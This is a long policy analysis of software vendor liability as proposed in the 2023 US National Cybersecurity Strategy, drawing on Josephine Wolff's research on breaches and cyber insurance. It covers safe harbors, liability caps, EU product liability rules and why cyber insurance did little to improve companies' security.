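# Josephine Wolff on software vendor liability and the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy

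## The 2023 proposal and Wolff's work on who pays for insecure software

The *National Cybersecurity Strategy*, which the Biden administration released on March 2, 2023, included a law on vendor liability among its objectives. The law would require software makers to pay for harm caused by insecurity in their products if they had failed to take reasonable precautions. American software companies had faced almost no such liability for decades.

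Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, studies who pays when computer security fails. Her two books examine the aftermath of data breaches and the market for cyber insurance, which covers the costs of breaches, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and similar incidents. A liability law is meant to shift such costs from one group of companies to another, so her research bears on whether the 2023 proposal would have worked.

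The 2023 strategy differed from those of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump by placing greater obligations on certain kinds of private companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). In *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, Dempsey (2023) wrote that earlier administrations had avoided vendor liability because manufacturers objected strongly, many people feared it would harm innovation, and the legal problems were hard.

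### Why vendors rarely pay

Suppose criminals exploit a flaw in a billing program to lock a hospital's records, and the hospital loses two weeks of revenue. The software license would probably block a suit against the vendor. Vendors routinely disclaim implied warranties (promises of quality that the law reads into a sale unless the contract excludes them). They also disclaim liability in tort (the law that lets people sue for harm apart from any contract) or cap what they would owe. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, found that courts routinely enforce these terms without closely examining whether they are unfair, even when the customer could not negotiate them. A vendor that expressly promised secure software could face a claim for breach of contract, but very few vendors make that promise.

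If the hospital got past the license, it would still face the economic loss rule. In many states this rule bars a suit over financial losses from someone else's carelessness unless the carelessness also injured a person or damaged property. In suits between strangers, judges defend the rule because they worry that a momentary slip could cause losses large enough to bankrupt even a rich company. When the parties had a contract, judges argue that the two sides could have bargained over remedies beforehand, and that tort law should not give one of them what it did not negotiate.

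The bargaining argument applies poorly to most software. Consumers have little or no power to negotiate a license, according to *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The worry about scale is harder to dismiss. In 2017 Russian-sponsored hackers inserted a destructive program, NotPetya, into a small Ukrainian company's accounting software, causing roughly $10 billion in losses. No company that size could pay for such losses, and Musser doubts that it could have kept the attackers out.

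Courts treat physical injury differently. They have let suits proceed over a heart monitor whose software failure burned a patient's heart, and over a truck that stalled in an open intersection because of a faulty computer chip. Plaintiffs can still lose these cases. In a suit over a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child's death, the family lost because its expert testimony on the software was inadequate, although the court accepted that a better-supported claim could have gone forward. Most freestanding software, however, controls nothing physical. It can expose data, delete it or shut a computer down, all of which count legally as purely financial injuries.

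The economic loss rule also varies by state. In 2014 a federal court considering a nationwide class action over a data breach at the retailer Target looked at eleven states' versions and concluded that six did not bar the claims on their face. Defendants in such cases are usually companies that, like Target, held the customers' data and suffered the breach. A customer whose card number leaks has dealt with the shop and has probably never heard of the company that wrote the shop's software.

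Regulators have also mostly pursued breached companies rather than software vendors. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sued the hotel group Wyndham over weak security. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, did sue a software vendor, SolarWinds, after Russian hackers compromised its Orion software. The court let the agency pursue claims of misleading statements about security but rejected its argument that existing statutes require a particular level of security. Neither agency's cases compensate the victims.

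Hamin, Brackett and Herr (2024) wrote in *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, that buyers cannot judge how secure a program is before they buy it, so they put little pressure on its maker. The maker then pays little if the program turns out to be insecure. Criminals share the blame for an attack, as does a hospital that ignores a security update for months. But vendors, unlike the hospital, mostly cannot be made to answer for their share.

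### Negligence, strict liability, standards of care and safe harbors

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. In *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024) give the example of a hard-coded password, which a programmer writes permanently into the product. Software engineers generally agree that no reasonable colleague would do this, so a vendor that did it would have to pay for the resulting damage.

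The standard of care is the level of precaution the law requires, and a vendor that falls below it is at fault. It can be well below the best anyone could do. Most states require doctors to provide the care that reasonably prudent doctors would consider acceptable, and a doctor who does so is not liable merely because the patient gets worse. By the same reasoning, a vendor could take every reasonable precaution, still have its software hacked by a foreign intelligence service, and not be liable.

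Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. If a car leaves the factory with a defective brake, the carmaker pays for the crash even if its inspections were excellent. Courts threw out the disclaimers on physical products as they adopted strict liability, but software licenses still carry similar ones.

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a vendor from liability if it can show that it met stated requirements. In medicine, for example, a legislature could protect doctors from suits over treatment that followed approved clinical guidelines. A safe harbor resembles a standard of care, but differs mainly in when a vendor can tell whether it has done enough. Under a general duty to be reasonable, the vendor learns this after a court has heard both sides' experts. With a safe harbor, it can read the requirements in advance,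 and proving that it met them should end the case early.

### What the strategy proposed

The liability proposal takes up about a page of the strategy, under Objective 3.3. The White House opens by saying that too many vendors ignore known good practice, ship products with insecure default settings or known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), and build in other people's code without checking it. They can do so cheaply because their market position lets them disclaim all liability by contract. The administration promised to work with Congress and industry on legislation and listed what it should contain.

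The proposed legislation would stop manufacturers and publishers "with market power" from "fully" disclaiming liability. This is narrower than Dempsey's summary, published on the day of the release, which says roughly that the legislation should stop vendors from disclaiming liability. A small company could apparently keep its disclaimer, and a large one might still cap its damages or exclude certain losses. A ban on disclaimers would also not be enough by itself to help the hospital, whose claim would still run into the economic loss rule, which Objective 3.3 does not mention. Musser notes that advocates of vendor liability usually want legislators to curtail or abolish the rule for software. Any bill that left it alone would change much less than the strategy's language suggests.

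The administration also wanted the legislation to set a standard of care, with higher standards for software in "specific high-risk scenarios", which the strategy does not list. The strategy's wording describes liability for negligence. Vendors would pay when they "fail to take reasonable precautions", and the administration conceded that even the most advanced security program cannot prevent every vulnerability. That concession would be irrelevant under strict liability, which would apply even to vendors that had taken reasonable precautions.

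The remaining element is a safe harbor for companies that "securely develop and maintain" their products. Its requirements would draw on current good practice, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework recommends practices such as tracking changes to code, auditing it for security, choosing secure default settings, and investigating reports of flaws. The government had already moved toward requiring its own software suppliers to follow the framework. The administration wanted the safe harbor to evolve as tools improved, and expected work on the safe harbor to "begin to shape" the standard of care.

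That left most of the drafting undone, including decisions about who would write the requirements and who could sue. The ONCD (2024), the White House office responsible for the strategy, brought law professors together in March 2024 to compare possible designs. By February 2025, Dempsey (2025) had conceded in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally assume the proposal had ended with the Biden presidency.

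### Why vendors, and why not open-source developers

The case for making vendors liable rests on a principle found throughout the strategy, that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Individuals, small businesses and local governments have little money or time for security, while a vendor can fix a flaw once for everyone. The White House argued that one person's outdated password or careless click should not have consequences for national security. Another argument was fairness between companies, since organizations that skimp on security impose costs on those that invest in it.

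Dempsey found a precedent in the early car industry. Carmakers used to argue that they owed nothing to drivers, because they sold to dealers, and that faulty wheels or brakes were the parts suppliers' responsibility. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, rejected both arguments in a case about a faulty wheel that another firm had made for Buick. Buick had put the finished car on the market and was able to test the parts. The comparison fits a vendor that builds a product from other people's code. It is less useful for claims over financial losses, because the Buick case concerned a driver's bodily injury, and tort law has never compensated lost revenue as readily.

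The same reasoning explains why the administration wanted to spare open-source developers from liability. Open-source software is code that its developers publish for anyone to use and change, usually for free and without guarantees. Commercial vendors build much of it into their products. The strategy would hold the vendor that sells the finished product responsible for it, rather than the developer of the open-source component.

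Hamin and colleagues agree with that choice. Many of these developers are academics and hobbyists, and the threat of a lawsuit could stop them from sharing code or contributing security fixes that popular projects need. A single package may also have hundreds of contributors, and a court would struggle to decide which of them to hold responsible. Of the 123 writings on software liability that the study reviewed, only nine discussed whether to include open-source developers, and none argued for it. Nine is a small number from which to infer a consensus.

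Sparing the developers leaves a gap. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, points to an exponential rise in software supply-chain attacks and doubts that technical tools and self-policing by open-source communities will do much about bad code. Requiring vendors to check the free components they use would help with code that ends up in commercial products, but it would not help organizations that download the same code directly.

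The strategy also called for stricter legal duties on organizations that hold personal data, so hacked companies would not have escaped responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Cyber Plan Would Hold Software Makers Responsible in Hacks* described the plan as an effort to shift blame from hacked companies to software and device makers, which is a fair description of Objective 3.3 but slightly misleading about the strategy as a whole. Objective 3.6 committed the administration to studying whether the federal government should support the cyber insurance market after a catastrophic attack.

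### Wolff's work

Wolff studied mathematics at Princeton and earned a doctorate in engineering systems at MIT. She taught at the Rochester Institute of Technology before joining Fletcher in 2019. Her first book, *You'll See This Message When It Is Too Late* (2018), is about the legal and economic aftermath of cybersecurity breaches. Her second, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), is about how insurers have dealt with ransomware, computer fraud and data breaches. Between the two books, she published an article on NotPetya and insurance exclusions for acts of war. These exclusions matter a good deal to a company that has lost money in an attack by a foreign state.

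Josephine Wolff's faculty profile at the Fletcher School lists liability for cybersecurity incidents first among her research interests. An older Tufts University profile more specifically lists the security responsibilities and liability of online intermediaries, the companies that stand between users and the services they reach. Her journalism covers the same problem. Slate's *Recently by Josephine Wolff* includes a 2021 headline about whether a hospital is to blame if a patient dies during a ransomware attack, and a 2022 headline about government workers who faced prison for failing to update software.

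Her published work is relevant to the 2023 proposal mainly through this research on breaches and insurance. Slate published nothing by her between February and September 2023, when the strategy was in the news. She had some contact with the debate that followed, since Hamin and colleagues thank her for comments on drafts of their study, but they don't say in the acknowledgment what her comments were.

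Wolff has come closest to the strategy's argument in the April 2026 podcast *Managing AI Risks* (Wolff, 2026). She explained that people in the technology industry often prefer liability to regulation because technology changes faster than legislatures act. If courts assign responsibility after an accident, companies have a reason to work out how to avoid the next one, and they can revise their methods in six months without waiting for Congress. She thought the point about speed was fair. It also exposes a difficulty for the strategy's safe harbor, which would have made a government framework central again and so needed a way to keep it current.

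Later in the conversation Wolff said a lesson from the history of cybersecurity was that "we don't want to wait and leave it to private companies". That had been the approach for many years, she said, until a ransomware attack shut down a fuel pipeline. This is close to the administration's view that market forces alone had not been enough. But she did not mention the strategy, and she went on to recommend reporting and safety requirements and did not call for more lawsuits.

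She also explained that when a company seeks coverage for an expensive new risk, the insurer worries that coverage will make the customer careless, so it sets conditions, much as fire insurers require sprinklers or smoke detectors. In AttackIQ's *Catastrophic Loss*, an earlier podcast, she said that ideally an insurer covering computer security would inspect a company's defenses and set the premium by how good they are. Under a vendor liability law, many vendors would presumably buy insurance against the new lawsuits, and their insurers would then have a similar say in how carefully they wrote their software.

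## Drafting and passing a vendor liability law

A legislator who wanted to turn the strategy's page on liability into a bill would have to decide what makes a vendor liable, who writes the standard of care, how a vendor qualifies for the safe harbor, and how much a vendor can owe. Dempsey answers most of these questions in *Standards for Software Liability* and explains his answers in a podcast, Pell and Dempsey's *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (2024). He proposes a list of flaws that would almost always make the vendor liable, a broader test for other flaws, and a safe harbor for vendors that follow sound development practices.

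### Careless conduct or a defective product

Under negligence, a court examines how the vendor worked, while under product liability, which covers defective goods, it examines the product itself. Writers on software have argued over the two approaches for decades. In a survey of 123 writings by Hamin and colleagues, 97 discussed product liability and 95 discussed negligence, but only seven endorsed both. Product liability had more supporters and more critics than negligence. Hamin and colleagues warn that their sample is not representative, so the counts are weak evidence of which approach has more support.

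The choice depends partly on the law's purpose. Product liability is attractive to legislators who mainly want to compensate victims, because a customer can recover damages even from a vendor that worked carefully. Legislators who mainly want better software need a standard that sets out what vendors must do. Hamin and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Writers who wanted compensation leaned toward strict product liability, while most of those who wanted better security endorsed standards for secure development.

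Product liability is less strict than it sounds for claims about a product's design, because the customer usually has to show that the vendor could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. Bambauer and Teplinsky point out that this requires expensive evidence about the alternatives and their costs. But a vendor cannot necessarily avoid liability by showing that it tried hard or followed industry practice.

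Dempsey thinks working this out in court would take too long. Before the government adopted safety standards for cars, judges and juries spent decades deciding case by case what was safe enough. Juries also give no reasons, so other vendors would learn little from a verdict against one of them. Dempsey would therefore start with a list of mistakes that programmers already know how to avoid, including default passwords and buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more input than it has room for, and an attacker uses the excess to insert malicious code. Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, describes these mistakes as "easy stuff that the vendor should have found and fixed".

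Many common software mistakes persist from year to year, which weakens the objection that software changes too quickly for any list. The MITRE Corporation, a research organization that works mostly for the federal government, publishes an annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and Dempsey notes that 15 of them appeared every year from 2019 to 2023. He accepts that no list could cover everything, and for unlisted flaws he would use the design test from product liability, case by case.

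Dempsey would also require that someone had exploited the flaw and caused actual damage. Some members of a working group he helped run wanted vendors to be liable for any flaw at all. He feared that people would then hunt for harmless bugs to sue over.

A bill would also need a rule for customers who don't install updates. Suppose a vendor releases a fix in March, and in June criminals use the old flaw against a hospital that never installed it. Holding the vendor liable would give it less reason to release fixes quickly, but excusing it would let it ship bad code and leave customers to install a flood of updates. Only 40 of the writings in the survey mentioned the customer's own conduct, and nine of those included a call for the law to take account of it. One option is to divide the loss according to how long the customer waited.

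### Who writes the standard

The strategy pointed to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. Dempsey thinks the framework would be a poor legal minimum because it lets the vendor decide how risky its own product is and which coding practices are "appropriate". A vendor that underestimates the risk can follow the framework and still ship insecure software. He adds that NIST never meant it to be a legal standard.

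States have nevertheless begun to use NIST's work this way. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi discusses a 2018 Ohio law with a safe harbor for businesses whose written security programs reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Supporters of NIST-based standards often cite the law, but it concerns how businesses run their own security, not whether the software they sell is safe.

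Dempsey would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already tracks the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit most, write the list of banned flaws. CISA would start from the 934 kinds of weakness that MITRE had catalogued, pick those concrete enough to put into law, and take public comments. He expected vendors to press for a weaker list. He would leave enforcement to lawsuits, mostly between businesses, rather than to CISA. He doubted that any regulator had the expertise and money to enforce the list.

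He suggested that industry could draft the safe harbor requirements and a government agency could approve them or send them back. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does this with security standards for the power grid. A stricter model would require approval before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Hamin and colleagues think this would stop much software development if it applied to every program, including video games by small independent developers.

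### What earns the safe harbor

A hypothetical vendor sells scheduling software to 2,000 businesses. It follows every step of a government-approved development process, but the software ships with a hard-coded password that a programmer forgot to remove and a novel bug that no standard test would have caught. Attackers exploit both flaws.

Strict liability would make the vendor pay for harm from both the password and the novel bug, assuming the court counted the bug as a defect. A safe harbor based only on process would protect it from paying for either, even though any competent reviewer would have objected to the password. Dempsey's scheme would make it pay for the password, which is on the list, but not for the bug, because his safe harbor covers hard-to-detect flaws. That seems the most sensible of the three results if the aim is better software, since the vendor could have removed the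 password at almost no cost. However, customers who lost money through the bug would get nothing.

A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, would similarly make vendors automatically liable for listed worst practices and automatically immune for listed best ones. A bill like this would have to specify which list prevails when a vendor has used practices from both.

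The list of best practices is harder to settle than the list of banned flaws. Dempsey would include recording every outside component, scanning code for errors with automated tools, and fuzz testing, which means feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks. He conceded that nobody had yet put together a list precise enough for a law.

Wolff gave a reason to be cautious about such lists in NetDiligence's May 2023 interview, *The Latest Thinking on Cybersecurity from Academia*. She wanted the industry to pay more attention to whether the "best practices" it encourages or requires are working. Her examples were making employees change passwords every 90 days and labeling email from outside the organization. She said organizations often do these things because everyone else does, without "any real, empirical data to show that they work".

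Wolff was talking about how organizations protect themselves and did not mention vendor liability or safe harbors, but her point raises a problem for a safe harbor based on current good practice. If one of the listed practices turned out to be useless, vendors would still get immunity for following it, and customers would have given up their right to sue without getting any extra security. Vendors would also have a reason to continue the practice, since they could lose their immunity by dropping it.

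Wolff's doubt does seem to extend to software development, since Bambauer and Teplinsky report a lack of good data on which behaviors improve code and by how much. The available measures, such as the number of defects per line of code, are rough, and even a baseline for comparison is hard to find. They argue that lawmakers can go ahead anyway, because people can recognize bad practices without perfect measurements. This is convincing for the banned flaws, because a password that anyone can look up is dangerous whether or not someone has run a study. It is less convincing for the safe harbor, which relies on the claim that a particular routine prevents breaches.

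Dempsey's design limits the harm from an ineffective practice, which could excuse only the flaws that are hard to find. A drafter could go further by giving compliant vendors a presumption of immunity that a customer could rebut with evidence, an option that Bambauer and Teplinsky mention. They also mention giving more protection for practices that inspire more confidence. Both options would bring back some of the expensive litigation that a safe harbor is supposed to avoid, but that may be acceptable while the evidence for the practices is so thin.

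A vendor must also prove that it complied. Letting vendors certify themselves is cheap, but only four of the 123 writings mentioned the idea and none endorsed it. Outside certification is more credible but can become very expensive. Bambauer and Teplinsky cite the Defense Department's certification program for contractors as a cautionary example. They also warn that large vendors might lobby for costly requirements that do little for security, because the cost would keep smaller rivals out.

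### How much a vendor would owe

If attackers used the hard-coded password to break into all 2,000 customers, and each lost $400,000, the vendor's exposure would be $800 million. A loss of $400,000 is at the low end of the mean incident costs estimated in several studies that Hamin and colleagues cite, which run from $400,000 to $7 million, but above the medians, which run from $50,000 to $250,000. For comparison, Progress Software, which faced lawsuits after criminals exploited its file-transfer program, had a $15 million cyber insurance policy, according to Dark Reading's *Software Security*.

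Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that supporters of liability have paid too little attention to this problem. Every customer runs the same code, so one mistake can hurt all of them at once. Losses also spread to people who never dealt with the vendor, such as the passengers of an airline whose computers fail. A few companies dominate many software markets, so a judgment that bankrupts one of them can leave its customers less secure.

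All three conditions were present in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update. The update crashed 8.5 million devices and caused damage estimated at more than $5.4 billion, according to *Cybersecurity Needs Secure Software* (Paulus, 2026). CrowdStrike had about a fifth of the market for software that protects individual devices.

An obvious remedy is to cap a vendor's liability. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress set up, proposed a cap of 15 percent of the vendor's annual revenue. Musser points out that the proposal did not make clear whether the cap applied to each lawsuit or to all of them together.

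If the hypothetical vendor earns $500 million a year, a limit of 15 percent is $75 million. Applying that limit to each lawsuit would have no effect, because no customer lost anywhere near that much, and the vendor would still owe $800 million. If the limit applied to the total instead, the vendor would pay only the first 187 customers in full. Customers would rush to sue, and those who waited to find out what had happened might get nothing.

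Musser proposes letting the vendor move all the claims into a single class action that no victim can leave. A court would then divide a limited fund, set as a percentage of the vendor's annual profits, among everyone with a claim. If the fund in the example were $75 million and the court split it equally, each customer would receive $37,500, or about 9 percent of its loss. The vendor would survive, but the customers would still bear $725 million of the damage. A law like this might do a good deal to make vendors careful, but it would do much less to compensate victims of the worst incidents.

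He also considers narrower rules. A law could begin with medical devices and self-driving cars, where flaws can injure people but are less likely to hurt millions at once. It could let only the vendor's direct customers sue, which would block claims by anyone else but would not help the hypothetical vendor, whose 2,000 victims are all direct customers. Banning class actions would reduce total liability but would leave people with small losses no practical way to sue.

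Even with a good safe harbor, the law would need a limit like this. Musser argues that if every vendor always qualified, the requirements would be too weak to improve anything, so some vendors will fail to qualify, as in the forgotten password example.

### Opposition and the need for Congress

The administration could not impose vendor liability by itself. Congress would have to override the disclaimers in software licenses, and probably classify software as a product before customers could bring product liability suits, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*. Roughly 80 percent of the Solarium Commission's 82 recommendations became policy, but the one on vendor liability did not.

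The software industry strongly opposed vendor liability. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, told The Record that companies worrying about liability might spend less time on more valuable work. Opponents also argued that phishing is a bigger problem than bad code, and that punishing a company for flaws that criminals deliberately exploit is unfair. In their view, customers can already negotiate over security or switch vendors.

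The last argument is the weakest, since most customers can't bargain over a license or judge a program's security. The point about criminals is stronger, but it supports holding vendors to a reasonable standard of care more than exempting them from liability.

On the 2026 podcast, Wolff described an industry preference for liability, though she was not discussing the strategy's bill. BSA's opposition suggests that this preference may weaken when someone proposes to increase liability. Her view that security should not be left to private companies is also hard to reconcile with the industry's confidence in the market.

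The fear that liability would slow innovation is more serious, particularly for small vendors. Paulus expects vendors to pass the cost on in higher prices, and she thinks security requirements burden small firms disproportionately. Dempsey replied in 2025 that large vendors were already failing to innovate in security. Many still wrote programs in old languages such as C, which allow dangerous memory errors. Google put 1.5 million lines of Rust, a newer language, into a 2022 version of Android and found no such errors in them. But Dempsey conceded that there was too much existing C code to rewrite, so a bill would need to treat old and new products differently.

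Even supporters of vendor liability disagreed about how to set the standard of care. Legal scholars urged the White House to rely on lawsuits, while Nick Leiserson of the Office of the National Cyber Director said officials were considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting that standard. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor who favors liability, worried that the office's many meetings with software companies would lead to a result that suited the companies. The office expected to finish its consultations by the end of March 2025, two months after Biden left office.

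### What the Biden and Trump administrations did

To act without Congress, Biden relied mainly on the government's power as a customer. Starting in 2024, as a result of a 2021 order, companies selling software to federal agencies had to attest that they had followed certain development practices. A company that lied could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. In January 2025 Biden ordered suppliers to submit evidence as well.

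None of this gave private customers a right to sue. The promises were also loosely worded. Suppliers had to attest, for example, that they encrypted sensitive data "to the extent practicable". Dempsey would have preferred them to promise that their products did not contain specific flaws, such as those on CISA's published list of bad practices.

The Trump administration dropped much of this. It reversed the effort to impose stricter security requirements on federal software suppliers and amended Biden's January 2025 order to remove parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), describes the new national strategy of March 2026 as a departure from Biden's attempt to shift liability toward developers.

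*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "address liability" in a sentence about simplifying regulations and reducing the burden of compliance. The context suggests that the White House means to protect companies from liability more than expose them to it, but the wording is too brief to be sure.

Congress has not passed a general vendor liability law, and one recent bill may limit liability instead. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) in September. Under the bill, a working group would write voluntary security practices for telecommunications companies and their suppliers, and outside assessors would certify companies that adopted them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill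 would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. Some senators, however, want more liability for AI companies. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports on an October bill about hacking by AI agents.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union has adopted laws of both kinds, though neither has had much time to work. Its revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, extends strict liability to software. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. In June, a German parliamentary committee was still considering the country's bill.

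The directive is much narrower than what American supporters of liability want. Companies and public authorities can't claim, and individuals can claim only for injury or for damage to property or data, not for purely financial losses. The 2,000 businesses in the example would therefore recover nothing. Lawmakers kept the directive narrow so that vendors could still insure themselves, and because they assumed that businesses could protect themselves by contract. Paulus objects that small companies can't bargain with large American vendors any more than consumers can. She wants a separate EU law that would let businesses recover financial losses, with caps that depend on the vendor's size.

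The Cyber Resilience Act relies mainly on regulation. When its main provisions take effect in December 2027, vendors will have to meet security requirements to sell in the EU, including fixing vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Many can certify their own products, but independent bodies must check especially important ones, such as firewalls. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of annual sales, whichever is greater, and customers will be able to bring claims against vendors that break the rules. Paulus doubts that Germany will enforce the Act strictly, because the head of the agency responsible has said it would generally not fine companies under a related cybersecurity law.

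Some experts told The Record that strict European rules might lead software companies to ask Congress for a milder American law. The directive gives them little reason to do so because it does not expose them to claims for business losses. The Cyber Resilience Act could give them more reason if national authorities start imposing large fines.

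## Checking whether liability improves security: the cyber insurance record

Supporters of software vendor liability expect the threat of lawsuits to make vendors more careful. But vendors would probably insure themselves against those lawsuits, so the effect of a liability law depends partly on what insurers do. Insurers can require security controls, such as encryption or multi-factor authentication (a login that requires more than a password), or charge safer customers less (risk-based pricing). If they do neither, a vendor can pay its premium without improving its security.

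Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance helped companies cover their costs and avoid liability but did little to strengthen their security.

### What insurance does to the incentive

Suppose a security control costs a firm $60,000 a year and reduces its expected annual losses from attacks by $100,000. An uninsured firm would buy the control and gain $40,000 a year. An insured firm might bear only 20 percent of its losses, through its deductible and whatever the policy excludes. The control would then save the firm $20,000 and the insurer $80,000. If the premium stayed the same, the firm would lose $40,000 a year by buying the control.

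If the insurer lowered the premium by the $80,000 it saved, the firm would again gain $40,000. The insurer could also keep part of the saving, since any discount above $40,000 would make the control worth buying. Alternatively, it could require the control as a condition of coverage. This would work if the firm valued the coverage at least $40,000 a year above its price and no competitor sold the same policy without the condition.

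Both methods require the insurer to know that the control works and that the firm has installed it properly. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers mostly knew neither.

### How cyber insurance grew

In 2002 someone stole information about thousands of California state employees from a government data center. Partly in response, the state passed the country's first breach notification law, which required companies to report breaches of Californians' personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it, and many did in class actions.

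Insurers began selling policies to cover the legal costs and settlements. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, found that breached firms spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating breaches, and $170,000 on notifying people. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the market's history into phases of experimentation, data breaches and ransomware.

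The federal government hoped the cyber insurance market would improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to make it grow. Officials and insurers believed insurers could use their claims records to learn which controls prevented attacks, then offer discounts to customers that adopted them. Insurers also renewed policies every year, whereas a new regulation could take many years.

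The market did grow, but insurers understood little about the risk and did not foresee the sharp rise in claims that ransomware caused in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). A general increase like this does not reward careful firms. In the example above, if the firm's premium doubled whether or not it bought the control, the firm would still lose $40,000 by buying it.

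### Why insurers could not reward good security

Insurers started with very little data. State laws made companies report breaches of personal information, but companies could keep quiet about most other attacks, and they usually did, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. As insurers built up their own claims records, attackers changed their methods, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites recent research that found the data shortage had improved only marginally.

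Congress eventually decided that the government should collect the data itself. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Biden signed in 2022, will require many operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties are not yet in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on November 10 that the rule had been under White House review since October 1. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report. The reports required by the new rule will go to CISA, so they will help insurers only if CISA shares what it learns.

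Insurers also had trouble judging individual customers. They mostly relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company used encryption and multi-factor authentication. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had set up the encryption badly or left some old accounts without the extra login step. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. That may be enough to keep an insurer solvent, but the firm in the example would still pay the same premium whether or not it improved its security.

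An insurer could have sent experts to inspect each customer's systems, but inspections cost money and annoy customers. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* describes a market in which customers and brokers sought out the insurers with the lowest standards and prices. An insurer that asked harder questions would have lost business to one that did not. This is probably the hardest problem to fix, because better data alone would not be enough.

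Wolff's doubts about untested "best practices" apply here too, since insurers often lacked good evidence about which controls to require.

### How lawsuits kept insurers from learning

The lawsuits made the shortage of evidence worse. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, conducted between 2020 and 2022. It reports that a hacked company often puts a lawyer in charge of its response, who then hires the technical investigators. This can keep the investigators' findings out of a later lawsuit, because the law protects some work done for a lawyer.

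After a 2020 court decision over a breach at the bank Capital One, many lawyers no longer trusted that protection, and some stopped asking for written reports. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Recommendations were another concern because if investigators listed nine improvements and the client made only three, the list could become evidence of negligence after the next attack.

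Insurers almost never saw written findings. They usually got a phone call instead, and some said what they heard was wrong or too vague to improve their pricing. They accepted this partly because secrecy protected them too, since they would have to pay if a customer lost a lawsuit. They also feared losing customers if they demanded more. One underwriter said the company had rebuilt its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020, but "from my understanding and not from real data".

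These are the participants' own accounts, and practices may have changed since 2022. Some insurers were already asking for reports on large claims, and one had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over every report. Still, the finding is awkward for supporters of liability, because lawsuits that were supposed to make companies learn from attacks gave lawyers a reason to stop anyone from writing the lessons down.

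Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating the investigation from the lawsuit. The law would keep investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, and in return hacked companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack.

### When one attack hits many customers

Insurers normally spread their risk by covering customers in different places and industries. A hurricane in Florida does not damage a factory in Oregon. But companies in both states may use Windows or Amazon's cloud service, and one flaw in either product could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Insurers have responded by limiting how much coverage they sell, setting high deductibles, and excluding some attacks by foreign states. They have also asked the government to share the largest losses.

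Schwarcz and Wolff treat limited coverage as another reason insurance failed to improve security, but it can also make a firm more careful. In the example, a firm that bore more than 60 percent of its losses would buy the control even with a fixed premium. However, the largest losses could bankrupt a firm, and its owners have little reason to spend money preventing losses they would never have to pay.

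### Signs of improvement

Wolff was less pessimistic in a May 2026 article in Tufts Now. She wrote that as incidents increased and insurers gained "a little more data", they became better able to resolve some liability claims and advise customers on security. This suggests that insurers can learn, but it is compatible with her earlier argument because she did not say that premiums had begun to reward good security.

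Some statistical evidence also supports this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, or the share of premiums each spent on claims and related legal costs. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the market grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims were surging. The paper attributes part of the gap to insurers that chose customers carefully, required security controls and advised customers on preventing losses.

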